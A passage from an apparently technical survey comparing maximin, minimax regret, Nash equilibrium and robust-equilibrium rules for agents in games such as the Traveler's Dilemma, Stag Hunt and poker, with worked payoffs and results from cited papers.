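| Minimax regret | 4.75 | 5.94 |
| Maximin | 5.5 | 6.125 |
| Always y | 4 | 8 |

Two maximin players do better than two Nash players because they reach the good outcome, where both choose y, 39% of the time instead of 6%. When a maximin player meets a Nash player, the maximin player's expected payoff is 5.75 and the Nash player's is 5.625. So in this game maximin, the most cautious of the three rules, has the best guarantee and also gives the best result when both players use the same rule.

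It is easy to confuse the payoff that maximin play guarantees with the payoff the players actually get. When Seven (2026) presented the game to a decision theory mailing list in *Maximin vs Nash*, Karl Schlag objected that a maximin payoff cannot exceed a Nash payoff. Seven replied that this is true of the guaranteed 5.5, but not of the 6.125 the players actually get.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that such examples do not depend on exact payoffs. If both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, there is an open set of games in which two maximin players both get more than they would in any equilibrium. "Open" means that if a game is in the set, every game with sufficiently similar payoffs is in it too.

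When each player has two actions, two maximin players cannot both do better than in every equilibrium. No equilibrium gives a player less than its security level, and a player whose maximin strategy is mixed gets exactly that level (leaving ties aside). So suppose both maximin strategies are single actions and both players get more than their security levels. The row player's worst case must then be the column that the other player did not choose. Its maximin row must be the best reply to that column, or it could have improved its guarantee by mixing in the other row. The same holds for the column player. If neither player would gain by deviating, the maximin outcome is itself an equilibrium. If one player would gain, the other's action is already the best reply to the new action, so the deviation leads to an equilibrium in which the player who moved is better off.

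The appendix of the same paper is more useful to a designer than a positive result about an open set, because it shows how often maximin does better than equilibrium play. It covers all 60,480 essentially different symmetric games in which each player has three actions and ranks the nine outcomes without ties, allowing only pure strategies. About 93% of these games have a pure equilibrium. In 1.83% of those, two maximin players both do better than in every equilibrium, while in 54.25% some equilibrium is better for both than the maximin outcome. If a game has just one pure equilibrium, maximin leads to the same outcome 73% of the time. When it does not, the equilibrium is better for both players about six times as often as maximin is. These proportions are poor support for maximin as a general habit, though nobody knows whether they resemble those in the games that software agents play.

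The ranking can also change without any change in the players' incentives. Suppose the agent receives a bonus that depends only on what its counterpart does. For any given action by the counterpart, the bonus adds the same amount to the payoff from each of the agent's actions, so best replies and equilibria stay the same. But the bonus can change which action has the best worst case and how much two maximin players earn. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use such bonuses to turn their three-action game into one where two maximin players get 6 each and two Nash players get 5.25 each. Further bonuses of 1 and −1 reduce the maximin players' payoff to 5 each without changing the Nash payoff, the maximin action or the guarantee. Best replies alone are therefore not enough to determine how much players lose by playing maximin.

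### When caution helps the counterpart

Some economic models in the same paper suggest when maximin does well. In one, two players each divide resources R between arms and production, then share the total output in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each spends half its resources on arms and gets 0.5R. A maximin player plans for a rival that spends everything on arms, and because extra arms gain little against such a rival, it spends only 0.41R on them. This guarantees it only 0.17R, but when two maximin players meet, each gets 0.59R.

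In another model, two firms choose how much to produce, up to a capacity limit. A maximin firm assumes that its rival will produce as much as it can, so it expects a low price and produces less. If both firms do this, the price stays high, and both earn more than in equilibrium as long as the limit is between one and two times the equilibrium output of a single firm. Above that range they produce too little and earn less than in equilibrium, and if the limit is three times the equilibrium output or more, they produce nothing.

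In both models, a player who prepares for the worst happens to benefit the other player. In the Stag Hunt, the cautious action instead harms a cooperating counterpart, who gets 0 instead of 1. A designer considering maximin for an agent could start by asking whether its caution would help or harm the others.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

In this literature, caution loses the most in a game about luggage claims. An airline has damaged two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each owner that amount. If they differ, the owner who claimed less gets the lower claim plus a reward of p, and the other gets the lower claim minus a penalty of p. With p = 2, an owner who claims $90 gets $92, and one who claims $100 gets $88.

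A maximin agent claims $2, which guarantees it $2, whereas any higher claim would pay nothing if the other player claimed $2. Claiming $2 is also the only Nash equilibrium, because if both players made the same higher claim, each would gain by claiming a dollar less.

Halpern and Pass instead apply minimax regret, considering only definite claims, not lotteries over them. Suppose the agent claims k and its counterpart claims m. Unless m is 2, the best reply is m − 1, which pays m + 1.

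- If k is above m, the agent gets m − 2 and its regret is 3.
- If k equals m, it gets m and its regret is 1.
- If k is below m, it gets k + 2 and its regret is m − k − 1, which can be as high as 99 − k.

Any claim from $96 to $100 therefore has a maximum regret of $3. Lower claims have a larger maximum regret, which is $97 for a claim of $2.

To choose among the remaining five claims, Halpern and Pass repeat the calculation, assuming that the counterpart also minimizes regret. They call this iterated regret minimization. The agent now considers only claims from 96 to 100 for itself and its counterpart. If it claims 97, it can fall short by at most 2. It falls 2 short against a claim of 100, where it gets 99 instead of 101, and against a claim of 96, where it gets 94 instead of 96. Each of the other four claims can fall short by 3, so the agent claims $97.

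This second step relies on regret being menu-dependent. If the agent could still compare its claim with a claim of 95, the best reply to 96 would pay 97, the regret of claiming 97 would rise back to 3, and all five claims would tie. A designer who fixes the list of options in advance to prevent manipulation would therefore get a claim anywhere from 96 to 100 rather than exactly 97. This hardly matters in practice, since nearly all the benefit comes from the first step.

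Claiming 97 is also not a best reply to itself, because an agent that knew its counterpart would claim 97 should claim 96. Halpern and Pass accept this. Their agent assumes nothing about its counterpart except to break ties, when it assumes that the counterpart also minimizes regret.

They also report a test of these claims against real opponents. Becker, Carter and Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies for the game with p = 2, and matched each of the 51 entries against all the others. The most successful claim was $97, which earned $85.09 on average. The least successful was $2, which earned $3.92. Claiming $2 guarantees at least $2, but it earned about $81 less than claiming $97 against these opponents, who were experts but weren't trying to hurt each other. An agent that claims $97 gives up that guarantee and would get nothing if its counterpart claimed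 $2.

Maximin recommends claiming $2 for any penalty above $1. Iterated regret minimization recommends claiming 101 − 2p dollars when the penalty p is below $50, which gives $81 for a penalty of $10 and $41 for a penalty of $30. Once the penalty reaches $50, it also recommends $2. Halpern and Pass point out that people behaved in a broadly similar way in experiments by Capra and colleagues, making high claims when the penalty was low and moving towards the minimum when it was high.

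In some games every option has the same guaranteed payoff, so maximin gives no basis for choosing between them. For example, two firms each set a price of up to $200. The cheaper firm sells all 100 units, or each sells 50 if the prices are equal. Since a rival could give its goods away, the guaranteed profit is zero at every price. If both firms use iterated regret minimization, they charge $100 and earn $5,000 each. In the better of the two equilibria, they charge $1 and earn $50 each.

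### Judging each action by its worst partner

A maximin agent can also undermine cooperation that depends on reputation. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models a population in which everyone has two encounters, one when young, with an old partner, and one when old, with a young partner. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets a bad mark on its record, which its next partner can see. Some agents are honest, which means they cooperate with anyone whose record is clean and defect against anyone else. The rest are strategic, and defect when old because no later partner will see their record.

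The interesting choice is the one a young strategic agent makes when its partner has a clean record. Mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. Defecting against a cooperator yields b, which is more than 1, and cooperating with a defector brings the agent a private loss of ℓ, which is between 0 and 1. Entering old age with a clean record is worth bq, where q is the probability that the next partner will cooperate with an agent that has a clean record.

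| | Honest partner | Strategic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 + bq | bq − ℓ |
| Agent defects | b | bq |

Whichever action the agent takes, its worst case is a strategic partner, who defects. Against that partner, cooperating gives the agent a payoff ℓ lower than defecting, and defecting does not damage its reputation because the partner defects too. A maximin agent therefore defects, however small ℓ is and however many agents are honest. Defecting against an honest partner would damage its reputation, but maximin ignores this because it considers only the worst case.

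An agent that maximizes expected payoff may do the opposite. Li and Lukyanov show that if b is 1.5 and at least half the population is honest, then in the only equilibrium every young strategic agent cooperates with partners who have clean records.

The other two rules also preserve cooperation in this case. Take b = 1.5 and q = 1. A regret minimizer that must choose one action outright risks a regret of ℓ if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates whenever ℓ is below 1. A robust Bayesian agent cooperates if every belief in its set gives the partner at least an even chance of being honest.

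### Nash play as a yardstick

Most of the favourable results above compare maximin with Nash equilibrium, which can be far worse for the players than what they could achieve together. The table gives payoffs per player in six games, and its last column shows the average payoff when the players maximize their total payoff. The load-balancing game has two agents, X = 1 and α = 0.8, and the arms game has R = 1.

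| Game | Guarantee | Two maximin players | Worst equilibrium | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Load balancing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Three-action game | 5.5 | 6.125 | 5.75 | 8 |
| Arms and production | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Traveler's Dilemma (p = 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 |

Two maximin players do at least as well as in the worst equilibrium in every row. In four of the six games, the guarantee alone equals the worst equilibrium payoff, so playing safe loses nothing by the standard of competitive safety analysis. The Traveler's Dilemma is one of those four, although two maximin players there get 2% of what they could have had. Even in the three-action game, where maximin beats Nash, both leave about a quarter of the possible payoff unclaimed. Tennenholtz notes that in his load-balancing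 game, both agents could get more than the safe strategy guarantees if they played repeatedly and a mediator could direct them.

Nash play can also be too high a standard, because players may fail to coordinate on the same equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe a game with two equilibria, one paying the players 4 and 2 and the other 3 and 5. If each player picks an equilibrium at random and plays their part in it, they mismatch half the time and get nothing, so each averages 1.75. Either player could have guaranteed 2 by playing maximin.

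Regret avoids both problems because it is defined without equilibrium. In the three-action game, maximin's largest regret is 2.5, close to the minimum possible of 2.25. In the Traveler's Dilemma, its largest regret is 97, when the agent could have kept it to 3.

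## Proofs about limited adversaries: guarantees against a set of likely behaviours

Much of the payoff a maximin agent gives up is lost to guarding against behaviour that almost no counterpart would choose. Several theorists have tried to restrict the guarantee to reasonably likely behaviour. The robust Bayesian rule already allows this, since a designer can leave implausible behaviour out of the belief set, but the rule takes the set as given. In a game, how counterparts are likely to behave depends on what they expect the agent to do, so most of the theories below derive the set from the game itself, usually by centring it on equilibrium play.

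### How far apart two behaviours are

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) lets each agent prepare for the worst behaviour within a set distance of the expected play. A probability distribution can be pictured as earth piled on the counterpart's possible actions. Turning one distribution into another means moving earth between actions, and each move takes work equal to the amount of earth times how far it travels. In its simplest version, the optimal-transport distance is the least total work needed to do this.

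Suppose the agent expects its counterpart to cooperate with probability 90%, but the true probability is 70%. If the distance between cooperating and defecting is 1, the distance between the expected and true behaviours is 0.2. Allowing a distance of 0.2 is slightly more permissive than ε-contamination with ε = 0.2, which lets the probability of cooperation fall only to 72% because it also replaces a fifth of the defections already in the forecast.

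With more than two actions, the designer can treat some as closer together than others. Suppose a seller is expected to charge $10. If distances are measured in dollars, moving probability 0.3 from $10 to $11 gives a distance of 0.3, while moving it to $20 gives a distance of 3. A radius of 0.3 therefore allows small deviations more often than large ones, whereas ε-contamination limits how often deviations occur regardless of their size.

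In a strategically robust equilibrium with radius r, each player's strategy maximizes its worst expected payoff over all behaviours within r of what the others actually play. If r is 0, the set contains only the actual behaviour, so each player plays an ordinary best reply and the result is a Nash equilibrium. If r is large enough to cover every distribution, each player plays maximin. This case is usually described as "infinite radius", but a radius of 1 is enough when no two actions are more than 1 apart. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that these equilibria exist under the same assumptions as Nash equilibria, and computing them is in the same complexity class. When a player faces several others, the set also includes coordinated deviations, so it allows for some collusion.

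### A car and a family at a crossing

Their main example has a father and daughter waiting to cross a street as an autonomous car approaches. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If the family waits, the car's payoff is highest when it maintains its speed, lower when it decelerates and zero when it stops. In a collision at full speed, the car loses 50 and the family loses 100, and the losses are much smaller if the car has slowed down. The family gains from crossing safely and loses a little by waiting.

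The game has two pure Nash equilibria and a mixed one. In one pure equilibrium the car maintains its speed and the family waits, and in the other the car stops and the family crosses. Both pure equilibria end badly if one side misjudges the other. The maximin strategies avoid any collision but produce gridlock, because the car stops and the family also waits.

The sensible outcome seems to be that the car slows down and the family waits. Neither theory recommends it. A car that is certain the family will wait should keep its speed, and a car that prepares for the worst should stop. With every pair of actions a distance of 1 apart, a moderate radius does pick it out:

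| Radius | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | Maintain and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Decelerate and wait |
| 0.66 and above | Stop and wait |

If at least 3% of families step out unexpectedly, decelerating gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining speed. In the last row, a radius of about two thirds is enough to make the agent play maximin, so an agent can play maximin without believing that its counterpart is entirely hostile.

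Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would slow down too. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* compared four game-theoretic models of such encounters and concluded that the encounters are not in line with the Nash equilibrium. This gives some support for considering alternatives to the Nash equilibrium, but it is not evidence for this particular one. The thresholds in the table also depend on the payoffs that Lanzetti and colleagues chose.

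### When caution raises everyone's payoff

Lanzetti and colleagues found in several simulations that all the players earned more as the radius grew, even when nobody deviated. They call this "coordination via robustification". It is unusual because an agent that prepares for deviations normally earns a little less when none occur.

One of their games is simple enough to solve by hand. A worker can shirk or work, and an employer can inspect or not. The worker's payoff is listed first.

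| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Work | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. The worker expects 5 and the employer −2.5. If both players have a radius r below 1/2, the worker fears that inspections are up to r more frequent than they seem, so an actual inspection rate of 1/2 − r is enough to make shirking unattractive. The employer similarly fears extra shirking, so it keeps inspecting even when the actual shirking rate is only 1/2 − r. Shirking and inspecting are both wasteful, and both become rarer. At r = 1/4, each occurs a quarter of the time, and the worker expects 5.625 and the employer 0.625.

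The gain is less impressive in two of the other games. In the free-rider game, each player can pay 0.4 towards a public good worth 1 to both, and one contribution is enough. Robustness raises each player's payoff from 0.6, in the equilibrium where both randomize, to at most 0.64. But there are also equilibria where exactly one player contributes, in which the contributor gets 0.6 and the other player gets 1. In the traffic game, based on Braess's paradox (in which adding a road makes everyone's journey slower), robustness improves the equilibrium with the highest total cost. In another equilibrium, the drivers take different routes and each has a cost of 14, the lowest they can both have.

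Competition between producers gives larger gains, but at someone else's expense. Suppose two firms sell the same good, and the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus their total output. Lanzetti and colleagues show that, if there is no limit on production, a robust firm behaves as if its unit cost were higher, here by exactly r. The firms then produce less, and working through the algebra gives these figures:

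| Radius | Output per firm | Price above cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

At a radius of 3, the firms produce exactly what a cartel would, which leaves their customers, who are not players in the game, worse off. At radii above 6, the firms themselves do worse than under Nash play, much as the maximin firms in the capacity model do when the limit is high.

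Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games*, extend the idea to large populations. Each agent guards against the worst total behaviour of the others within some distance of the expected total. They apply this to owners of electric vehicles deciding when to charge. Robust owners spread their demand more evenly, and in some settings a well-chosen distance leads to the lowest possible total cost. This total does count everyone in the game, so the result is better evidence for the benefits of robustness than the cartel example.

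These results are not a general theorem about payoffs. The radius makes no difference in two-player zero-sum games, where Nash and maximin strategies coincide, or in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is dominant. In the Stag Hunt, mutual defection is a strategically robust equilibrium at every radius, but mutual cooperation is one only up to a radius of 1/2. Above that, each player gets 1/4 instead of 1. As with maximin, the effect on payoffs seems to depend largely on whether an agent's cautious action helps or hurts the others.

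### Charging the adversary for deviating

*Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) extends the approach to games that unfold over time, where several controllers steer one system and mistakes accumulate. The system follows a linear rule, and each player's costs depend on the squares of the system's state and the players' inputs. Each player imagines an adversary that replaces the others' inputs with harmful ones. The adversary incurs a penalty of m times the squared size of its deviation at each step, rather than being confined to a set. An infinite m gives Nash play, and lowering m gives the adversary more power. If m is too low, the adversary can drive the cost to infinity and the equilibrium no longer exists. A player can also choose a different penalty for each of the other players, depending on how reliable that player seems.

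The penalty makes the guarantee apply to deviations of any size, though the bound becomes weak when they are large. Let J be the highest value the adversary can achieve for the player's cost minus the penalty. If the squares of the real counterparts' deviations add up to D, it follows directly from the definition of J that the player's cost is at most J + mD.

In one simulation, two players try to bring a system to a target in three steps, and a random constant error disturbs the second player's inputs. Over 100,000 runs, the first player's costs were as follows.

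| Percentile of cost | Nash | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 25th | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 50th | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| 75th | 3.82 | 3.01 |
| 95th | 10.80 | 8.12 |

The robust player does worse in the easy cases, but its cost is about 25% lower at the 95th percentile. In a version without errors, however, the players' total cost fell slightly as they became more robust. Each player put in more effort in case the other did too little, which brought the system closer to the target.

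### Limiting the adversary but minimizing regret

Renou and Schlag guard against regret, whereas the theories so far guard against a low payoff or a high cost. In their ε-minimax regret equilibrium, each player minimizes its highest expected regret over an ε-contamination set built around the forecast that the other players will follow the equilibrium.

Their main application is price competition. Two firms with no production costs offer the same good to a buyer who will pay up to 1, and the cheaper firm makes the sale. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms charge 0 because each would undercut any higher price. Firms that follow the robust Bayesian rule with the same belief sets also charge 0 and earn nothing, however small ε is, because the worst-case rival charges 0.

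A regret minimizer has two things to worry about. It may charge too much and lose the sale, or charge too little and discover that its rival was charging 1. For ε below about 0.39, Renou and Schlag show that both firms choose random prices between ε and 1, with the probability of a price of at most p equal to

G(p) = (1 − ε/p)/(1 − ε).

To see why, suppose the rival follows G with probability 1 − ε and charges 1 otherwise, which is the case the firm would regret most. A firm charging p makes the sale with probability (1 − ε)(1 − G(p)) + ε = ε/p. Its expected revenue is therefore ε at every price in the range, so it has no reason to prefer one price to another.

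When ε is 0.1, the average price is 0.256, and two such firms earn about 0.083 each. Even 1% of doubt raises the average price from 0 to almost 0.05. Renou and Schlag note that experiments and market data also show prices above cost and differences between sellers' prices. The regret minimizer earns more against a likely rival, but its guaranteed profit is still 0, since a rival can always charge less than ε.

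With more firms, it matters a great deal whether each firm doubts its rivals separately or as a group. For five firms and ε = 0.1, Renou and Schlag's formulas give an average posted price of about 0.04 with separate doubt and 0.54 with group doubt, because in the second case all four rivals are far more likely to abandon the equilibrium at once.

Minimizing regret does not always lead to the better outcome. Another game in the same paper gives both players 3 if both are cautious and −3 if both are bold. If only one is bold, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Once ε reaches 0.4, robust Bayesian players can both be cautious in equilibrium and get 3 each. Regret minimizers never do this, because each would regret not being bold and getting 5. When ε is above 0.4, their only equilibrium is for each to be cautious 60% of the time, which gives them an average of 1.8 each.

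### Who counts as a plausible adversary

Economists had combined equilibrium with the robust Bayesian rule well before this. In Klibanoff's equilibrium with uncertainty aversion (1996), each player follows that rule with a belief set that must contain what the others actually do. The set can include counterparts who act irrationally. Lo's belief equilibrium (1996) excludes them by assuming that everyone knows everyone is rational, so a player is certain that a counterpart with a strictly dominant action will take it. That assumption is too strong for an agent that deals with strangers' software, which may be broken. Dow and Werlang (1994) represent doubt by probabilities that need not add up to one, and assign the missing weight to the worst outcome.

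The more recent *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) assumes that each counterpart plays a best reply with probability 1 − ε and tries to minimize the agent's payoff with probability ε. In the paper's version of Chicken, two drivers head for a narrow bridge. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 1. Both get 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. Going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver goes straight less than 10% of the time. A counterpart trying to minimize the agent's payoff always goes straight, so an agent with ε above 0.1 always swerves, which is the maximin strategy. In the paper's security game, where a guard protects one of three targets, values of ε between about 0.31 and 0.57 instead give a strategy that is neither Nash nor maximin.

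A safe equilibrium seems to protect an agent against some out-of-equilibrium play, at least with two players, although Lanzetti and colleagues object that it cannot. The agent plays a best reply to the mixture of the opponent's rational and hostile parts, and the hostile part minimises the agent's payoff. By the minimax theorem, the agent is therefore following the robust Bayesian rule with ε-contamination around the rational part, and its guarantee covers every behaviour in that set. The set may well be the wrong one, but all of these theories have that problem.

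Mehmet Ismail's optimin criterion considers only deviations that benefit the player who makes them. It evaluates a plan by the lowest payoff each player could get under such deviations, and then looks for a plan that no other plan improves on for everyone. In the Traveler's Dilemma with a penalty of 2, suppose both players plan to claim $100. The only profitable deviation is to claim $99, which leaves the other player with $97, so optimin counts $97 as guaranteed, compared with $2 under maximin. In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, so optimin counts its payoff of 1 as guaranteed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and both players defect under optimin.

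These figures depend on the assumption that the agent knows what benefits its counterpart. A cooperator can still get 0 if the other hunter is malicious or makes a mistake, or if the designer got that hunter's payoffs wrong.

### Choosing the set

Guarantees that confine the adversary to a set do not apply when the true behaviour lies outside it. A set that is too small can therefore give false confidence, but expanding it too far reduces the problem to maximin. The designer also has to decide where to centre the set. Centring it on an equilibrium assumes that the counterparts are playing roughly the same equilibrium as the agent, which is hard to justify for strangers when a game has several equilibria.

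Ganzfried suggests setting ε from beliefs about the opponent and domain knowledge, with higher values where lives are at risk, as in driving. Beliefs about the opponent are a reasonable basis, but the stakes are less so, because if the payoffs already reflect how bad a crash is, raising ε for the same reason counts it twice. He also points out that an "irrational" opponent may just have a different model of the game or have computed a different equilibrium. This is a reason not to make ε very small, even among competent agents.

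A record of past encounters can help. Suppose a counterpart has cooperated in 90 of 100 independent encounters. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, its true rate of cooperation is within about 14 percentage points of 90% with at least 95% confidence. An agent could use 0.14 as its radius, and it would then cooperate in the Stag Hunt, since the lowest rate in the set is 76%. But the calculation assumes that the counterpart's behaviour does not change. A hostile counterpart can cooperate for a hundred encounters to earn this trust and then defect when it matters. (Infra-Bayesian agents, a more ambitious design, update their belief sets as they learn.)

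Sometimes the exact size of the set hardly matters. In the crossing example, any radius from 0.11 to 0.65 gives the same answer, so a designer needs only a rough estimate. In Chicken, however, the answer changes abruptly at 10%, and an error of a few percentage points could put the agent on the wrong side of that threshold. A designer can at least compute where such thresholds lie before choosing a size.

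Damer and Gini's restricted response addresses the objection more directly by guaranteeing a minimum payoff against every behaviour. The agent responds to a prediction of its counterpart's play, but uses only strategies that are ε-safe for a chosen margin ε. The method also allows for a counterpart that best-responds to the agent instead of playing as predicted.

In the Stag Hunt, cooperating with probability p lowers the agent's worst-case payoff by p/4, so a margin of 0.05 lets it cooperate up to 20% of the time. If it correctly predicts cooperation, it gets 0.80 instead of the 0.75 it would get by always defecting. This gain equals the amount it put at risk, so the risk is worthwhile only if the prediction is more likely than not to be right. If joint cooperation yields 10 instead of 1, the same margin raises the payoff from 0.75 to 2.6, a gain of 37 times the amount at risk. In both cases,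 the agent is guaranteed at least 0.20 even if the prediction is completely wrong.

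## Zero-sum games: using an opponent's mistakes without losing the guarantee

Players in a two-player zero-sum game cannot gain by cooperating, so an agent that keeps a worst-case guarantee gives up only the extra payoff it could have won from weak opponents. This loss is unusually easy to measure. Maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same in these games, and they guarantee a payoff called the value of the game. If the game is small, a computer can calculate this value and the worst-case payoff of any strategy almost exactly.

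In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, choosing each action with probability 1/3 guarantees an average of 0 but earns no more than that, even against the worst player. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) reran a tournament between 24 programs that tried to predict each other's moves and one player that chose at random, and the random player came 20th.

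An agent that acts on a prediction about its opponent risks losing more if the prediction is wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) works out the trade-off for matching pennies, where the agent wins 1 if its coin matches the opponent's and loses 1 otherwise. Suppose the agent predicts heads and plays heads with probability (1 + λ)/2. If the prediction is right, its expected payoff is λ, and its regret, the shortfall from what the best reply would earn, is 1 − λ. If the opponent always plays tails, its expected payoff is −λ and its regret is 1 + λ. The two regrets add up to 2 for every λ, so no strategy can reduce both. In a repeated game, however, the agent can sometimes take risks without losing its guarantee, because its gains from the opponent's earlier mistakes can cover the possible losses.

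### A margin that changes with results

McCracken and Bowling introduced ε-safe strategies, along with a method for adjusting ε, the permitted shortfall from the security level, during play. They called the method Safe Policy Selection. In each round, the agent

1. plays the ε-safe strategy that does best against its prediction,
2. observes the opponent's action and works out what its own strategy earned against that action on average,
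3. adds this average, minus the value of the game, to ε, and
4. adds a small allowance, which shrinks as the game goes on.

In the worst case, the opponent uses up the whole margin every round, leaving only the new allowance as the margin for the next round. The agent's total expected loss therefore cannot exceed the sum of the allowances. McCracken and Bowling used an allowance of 1/t in round t of rock-paper-scissors. These allowances add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, and the worst-case average loss per round tends to zero.

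They then gave the method to each of the 24 programs. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher in total over their 24 matches of 1,000 rounds, and none scored significantly lower. The weakest program's total rose from −19,674 to 101, while the champion's fell slightly, from 4,123 to 4,116. A middling program that had been losing to the champion by 519 points lost by only 14 with the method. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that switches between the prediction and random play based on their past results, also helped the weak programs but significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones.

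### Risking only expected winnings

The allowances in Safe Policy Selection let the agent fall slightly below its guarantee in any finite match. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) removed these allowances in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. Under their rule, "risk what you've won in expectation", the margin starts at zero and grows only when the agent's expected payoff exceeds the value of the game.

An agent following this rule can never exploit anyone in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The only 0-safe strategy is to play each action a third of the time, which earns exactly 0 whatever the opponent plays, so the margin stays at zero. To raise the margin above zero, the agent needs the opponent to play something that is not a best reply to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. Poker players can give many gifts, such as folding an unbeatable hand.

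We can add a gift to rock-paper-scissors by letting the opponent pass, which gives the agent 0.1 whatever it threw. The value is still 0, since the opponent doesn't have to pass. Suppose the agent predicts Rock every round and has k in its ledger, the running total that serves as its margin. For k up to 1/3, its best permitted strategy moves a probability of k from Scissors to Paper. Its expected payoff is then 2k against Rock and −k against Paper or Scissors.

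| Round | Ledger before | Probability moved to Paper | Opponent | Expected payoff | Actual payoff | Ledger after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Passes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Rock | 0.2 | −1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Scissors | −0.3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Rock | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Passes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The ledger is the agent's total expected profit so far, relative to the value of the game. The agent never risks more than the ledger's balance, so the balance cannot become negative. The agent's total expected payoff therefore never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees, even if the opponent knows the rule.

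The ledger leaves out the actual payoffs because they depend partly on luck. In round 4 the agent won a point by chance, although its opponent had given nothing away. If the agent counted such wins, then after winning the first round it would have a whole point to risk and would play Paper for certain, and an opponent who knew this would throw Scissors. The agent wins the first round a third of the time, and it would then lose that point in the second round, while its first-round losses would stand. Over two rounds it would therefore expect −1/3 instead of 0.

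The accounting is harder in poker, because the agent sees how its opponent played one hand but not how the opponent would have played the others. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule therefore assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation that did not arise, so the agent gets credit only for mistakes it has seen.

### When the equilibrium is only approximate

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their methods on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single bet, where the exact equilibrium is known. In larger games, programs usually have only an approximate equilibrium, so they cannot guarantee the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, instead measure winnings from the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy.

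Jeary and Turrini tried this on Kuhn poker with six cards, using the four types of opponent from the 2015 paper. One type plays at random. Another, the "dynamic" opponent, does so for 100 hands and then plays a best reply to the agent for the remaining 900. To imitate the shortcuts that large games require, they also solved smaller versions of the game and extended the solutions to six cards. The table gives average payoffs per hand over 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands.

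| | Starting strategy from 6 cards | Starting strategy from 3 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case of starting strategy | −0.061 | −0.098 |
| Random opponent, no exploitation | 0.141 | 0.036 |
| Random opponent, risking expected winnings | 0.270 | 0.481 |
| Dynamic opponent, no exploitation | −0.041 | −0.085 |
| Dynamic opponent, risking expected winnings | −0.035 | −0.047 |

The six-card column is close to a test of the original 2015 rule, because the starting strategy there is nearly exact. Exploitation almost doubled the agent's profit against the random opponent and still slightly improved its result against the opponent that turned hostile.

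The cruder starting strategy guaranteed a lower minimum payoff but, surprisingly, earned more against the random player. The lower minimum is probably why. Whenever the opponent fails to exploit the strategy's flaws, the agent counts the difference as winnings, so it soon has more to risk.

Jeary and Turrini also tested a variant that saves up its winnings and exploits the opponent only near the end. Against the dynamic opponent, it did slightly worse than no exploitation in all eight settings they tried. That opponent had stopped making mistakes by the time the variant began to exploit it.

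### Guarding against a wrong prediction

Other researchers accept a limited expected loss to exploit opponents sooner. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, Wang, Boularias and colleagues (2011) keep a set of strategies that contains the opponent's true one with high probability, and guarantee an expected payoff above the minimax value with high probability. They used the method to help a table-tennis robot choose a forehand, backhand or middle position before a human served.

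The restricted Nash response, a method from 2007, solves an altered game in which the opponent follows the agent's prediction with probability p and plays freely otherwise. This is the robust Bayesian rule with ε-contamination, where ε = 1 − p. But the agent has to solve the whole game again whenever its prediction changes.

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022), avoid this by solving only the part of the game that the players have reached. They give weight α to doing well against the hands the opponent probably holds and weight 1 − α to doing well against any hands. They also bound the exploitability of the result, which is how much a best-responding opponent can win beyond the value of the game. Compared with the best strategy that could have been used in that part of the game, exploitability rises by at most

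2Δ/(1 − (2τ + 1)α).

Here Δ measures the flaws in the agent's original strategy, and τ is the largest proportional difference between the opponent's estimated hand probabilities and those in equilibrium. With τ = 1, the bound is 2Δ at α = 0 and 5Δ at α = 0.2, and there is no bound at α = 1/3. A large τ means the opponent seems far from equilibrium, so the guarantee is weakest against the opponents who look most worth exploiting.

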